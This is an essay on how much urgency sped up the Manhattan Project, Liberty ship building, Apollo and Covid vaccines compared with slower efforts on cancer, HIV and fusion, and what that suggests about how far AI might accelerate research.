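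Another measurement had to wait for a reactor. The laboratory had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. But reactor-made plutonium contains an isotope that splits by itself, which would have set off the bomb too early. Glenn Seaborg, one of plutonium's discoverers, suspected this in 1943, but physicists couldn't measure it until the first reactor-made samples arrived in April 1944. In July the laboratory reorganised itself around implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the plutonium from the Hanford reactors in Washington state would have been useless without implosion. The laboratory tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945, a year after the reorganisation.

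The project's roughly $2 billion paid for parallel paths. It made bombs from both uranium and plutonium, and used three methods to enrich the uranium. The uranium gun bomb went ahead when the plutonium gun failed, and its designers were so confident that they never tested it before use. Hanford's engineers had given their first reactor about 500 spare fuel channels. When it stalled in September 1944 because a by-product was absorbing its neutrons, they filled the spare channels and got it working. But money couldn't make uranium turn into plutonium faster, and the first Hanford plutonium reached Los Alamos about four months after the reactor started.

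### Liberty ships

Wartime shipbuilding is a purer test of production, because it needed almost no new science. In spring 1941 the American government ordered 312 Liberty ships, which were plain cargo ships that were easy to standardise. Workers launched the first that September, after 150 days, while also building the shipyard, according to *Liberty Ship SS Robert E. Peary built in 4 days*. By the middle of the war, the average ship took 42 days (Maritime Reporter, 2014).

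The Liberty ship *Robert E. Peary* was launched in November 1942, a record 4 days and 15 hours after its keel was laid. Maritime Reporter calls it a publicity stunt, and fitting out the ship took another three days. An average Liberty ship took 592,000 hours of labour, according to SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*. Doing all that work in seven and a half days would have required about 3,200 people working at any given time, day and night, or 24 for each metre of the ship. Workers must have done most of it before the keel was laid, in shops that made large sections of the hull.

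Money bought yards, cranes and welding equipment. In 2001 the economist Peter Thompson found that new equipment accounted for a large part of the gains previously credited to learning, which is another reason to doubt that Wright's law depends only on volume. But the yards had to wait for bad weather to expose a flaw in the hulls. The steel turned brittle in cold seas, and cracks could run straight through the welded hulls, where a riveted joint might have stopped them. Several ships broke in two before engineers understood the problem and changed the design.

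### Apollo

President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, and two astronauts landed in July 1969. Apollo's share of federal spending peaked at several per cent, and the money again paid for overlapping work. American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes* describes how NASA developed one spacecraft and its successor at the same time, because the deadline left no time to finish and test the first before starting the second.

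The most important saving came from a change in testing. Rocket engineers had learned not to make more than one major change between test flights, according to Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. They would first fly the bottom stage with dummy stages on top, then add a working second stage. In October 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed flight programme, told them to fly the Saturn V with all its stages working on its first launch. That launch succeeded in November 1967, and the first Moon landing came on the rocket's sixth flight. The decision required no new physics, so it is good evidence that better planning can remove whole rounds of testing.

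Apollo could not skip other tests. The Saturn V's main engines had violent pressure waves that no theory could predict, and engineers cured them by changing the fuel injectors through about 2,000 full-scale firings. They set off small bombs inside running engines to check that the waves died away. In January 1967 a launch-pad fire killed three astronauts, and almost 21 months passed before anyone flew in an Apollo spacecraft. According to NASA (2023), the agency planned in 1962 to begin Apollo's flights in Earth orbit in 1965, so the first crewed one came about three years late.

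By 1969 the gaps between Saturn V launches were 72, 76 and 59 days. Starship's three most recent gaps averaged 58 days, only slightly shorter after more than half a century of improvements in computers.

### Covid vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March, and Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published. *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), by CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines against epidemics, reconstructs how developers did it.

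Covid-19 vaccine programmes saved time mostly by cutting the waits between steps. Companies had typically lost about 12 months to handovers and committee meetings, and they cut this to less than three weeks. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports one company's account that it would normally take six months to review one trial before starting the next, but had taken three weeks. The American government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, backing six vaccines and paying for large-scale production before anyone knew which would work. Even so, manufacturers waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week.

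Pfizer's main trial began on 27 July, and the company applied for authorisation on 20 November, 116 days later. Volunteers received two doses 21 days apart, and American regulators wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second. The dose interval and follow-up took about 81 of the 116 days. The trial also needed people to catch Covid, and because the epidemic was spreading fast, 170 had done so by mid-November, 162 of them in the placebo group. China and Russia authorised vaccines in July and August without waiting for such results, relying on safety and antibody data.

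Moderna's collaborators designed its vaccine within a day of the sequence's release, so even an instant design would have saved only one of the 342 days that Moderna took. But that speed depended on years of earlier work. The virus enters cells using a spike-shaped protein that changes shape in the process, and the body makes better antibodies if it encounters the protein in its earlier shape. A small group of scientists learned to hold the protein in that shape by swapping two of its building blocks for stiffer ones (Kramer, 2020, *They spent 12 years solving a puzzle*). The technique grew out of research on HIV, and they had already tried it on MERS, a related virus. Companies had also spent over two decades learning to deliver messenger RNA, the genetic instructions from which cells make the protein, according to King (2024), *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*.

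The speed depended on more than the protein trick, which was ready for MERS first. Doctors identified MERS in 2012 and it has killed more than 30% of the people known to have caught it, yet it still has no vaccine (Powell and Palanski, 2025). MERS causes only small outbreaks, so few companies want to pay for a vaccine, and few people in a trial would be infected.

### How much faster than usual

The speed-up depends heavily on what one compares each programme with. The table uses the nearest thing to ordinary practice in each case.

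| Programme | Time taken | Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, approval to test | 3.5 years | Britain, 5.8 years; China, 9.8 years | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Liberty ship, mid-war average | 42 days | First ship, 150 days | 3.6 |
| Saturn V, approval to first flight | 5.8 years | NASA's Space Launch System, 12.1 years | 2.1 |
| Covid vaccine, sequence to authorisation | 326 days | Fastest earlier vaccine, 4 years; average, 10 years | 4.5 to 11 |

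The comparisons are rough. Britain and China had less money than the Manhattan Project but already knew that a bomb would work. The Space Launch System reused engines from the Space Shuttle, which should have made it quicker to build, but its yearly budgets were much smaller. The vaccine figures come from *The quest for more effective vaccine markets*, and the elevenfold speed-up compares the fastest Covid vaccine with the average vaccine. Developers started 369 Covid vaccines within two years, and the quickest of so many would beat the average even without an emergency. Among the ten successful vaccines that CEPI examined, the median time was about 425 days.

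Emergency programmes therefore usually went two to five times as fast as ordinary ones. Only the vaccines approached the tenfold speed-up that people in the middle camp expect from AI.

### Programmes that stayed slow

These four cases are famous because they succeeded. Governments also tended to choose goals that experts already thought feasible. In 1961 Kennedy asked his vice-president for a space programme "in which we could win", and the government chose a Moon landing. To judge how much urgency can speed up a programme, one also has to count the urgent programmes that stayed slow.

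President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. Researchers in 1971 lacked basic facts about the disease. They first showed in 1976 that normal cells carry genes that can cause cancer, and they could not read a tumour's DNA cheaply until decades later. They could move fast when they knew the cause. Imatinib, which blocks the faulty protein behind one kind of leukaemia, went from first patient to approval in under three years.

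The absence of an HIV vaccine is harder to explain by a lack of effort. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years. Several large trials have since failed, and only one, which ended in Thailand in 2009, found any protection (about 31%). Almost nobody clears the virus naturally, so researchers can't copy a successful immune response, and the virus mutates very quickly. Researchers lacked both ideas and data, and each idea took three to six years to test in people. One vaccine protected monkeys from a related virus and then failed in humans. The first HIV drug, by contrast, won approval in 1987, about 25 months after a laboratory first saw it work against the virus. Chemists had already made the compound in 1964 as a possible cancer drug.

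Fusion power is weaker evidence of a physical limit, because it never received emergency funding. In 1976 American planners estimated that a maximum effort could produce a demonstration plant by about 1990, but Congress never funded that effort. The field also learns slowly because much of its data comes from a few enormous machines. Seven partners agreed in 2006 to build ITER, a large test reactor in France, and it is still under construction.

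More thinking would probably have helped all three. A better theory of immunity might have ruled out some HIV vaccines before their trials, and a better reactor design might have allowed a smaller machine. But cancer researchers in 1971 could hardly have deduced which genes mattered, and urgency did not get them the instruments they needed any sooner than 1970s technology allowed.

### Slack and fixed time

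The fast programmes arguably show how much time normal practice wastes. Cutting a six-month review to three weeks required no discovery. Mueller remembered deploying missiles within two years of starting the programme, and told the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project (1998) that engineers had partly lost this ability because they did "everything by rote". An AI that planned well and had the authority to act on its plans might make emergency speed normal. But some of the slowness is deliberate, because building factories for vaccines that may fail makes sense when each day of delay means thousands of deaths, and few diseases justify it.

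The other reading is that every programme ran into a minimum of months or years. By the time Britain authorised the first vaccine, Covid had killed about 1.6 million people, so there was strong reason to hurry. CEPI estimated that combining the best practice of every developer would still take 250 to 300 days, only 15% to 25% faster than the quickest vaccines. To reach 100 days, its plan also has developers prepare prototype vaccines beforehand for each dangerous family of viruses, and regulators authorise a new vaccine for the people at highest risk on antibody evidence, before the trial shows that it prevents disease. Anthony Fauci, who led the American infectious disease institute, calls the goal partly "wishful thinking". In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career*, he doubts that manufacturers could make enough doses for everyone in that time.

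Each reading is right about part of the work, and the Pfizer trial shows how to separate the parts. Any planner who accepted the regulators' rules would have needed the same 81 days of dosing and follow-up. The first small trials also need perhaps five weeks to show whether volunteers make antibodies. If everything else had taken no time, the vaccine would have taken almost four months instead of eleven, less than three times as fast.

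### From human teams to AI

The fastest time people have achieved for a job shows that it can be done at least that fast, but not that it can't be done faster. Human planners missed some shortcuts and rejected others. In 2020, researchers could have deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch Covid, but the first study to infect volunteers began in Britain only in 2021, and it didn't test a vaccine. Past speeds therefore indicate a limit on AI only for steps where people were simply waiting, such as for a reactor to make plutonium.

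These programmes also began after much of the research had been done. The time counted for the COVID-19 vaccines leaves out twelve years of work on the spike protein, and the *Peary*'s record leaves out the work done before its keel was laid. The Manhattan Project is the main exception, since it finished less than seven years after the discovery of fission. In programmes like the others, AI might save the most time in the earlier research, which small groups did with little money and no deadline. Fewer than 30 families of viruses are known to cause disease in people, and an AI could work on prototype vaccines for all of them at once. That would make the next emergency much shorter, although the prototypes would still have to be tested in people first.

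The choice of cases biases the record the other way, because urgency achieved these speed-ups of two to five times on problems that were ready to solve. On a problem like the HIV vaccine, with no known answer and several years between attempts, an AI's speed would depend on how many attempts it needed. No emergency programme has shown how far better thinking can reduce that number.
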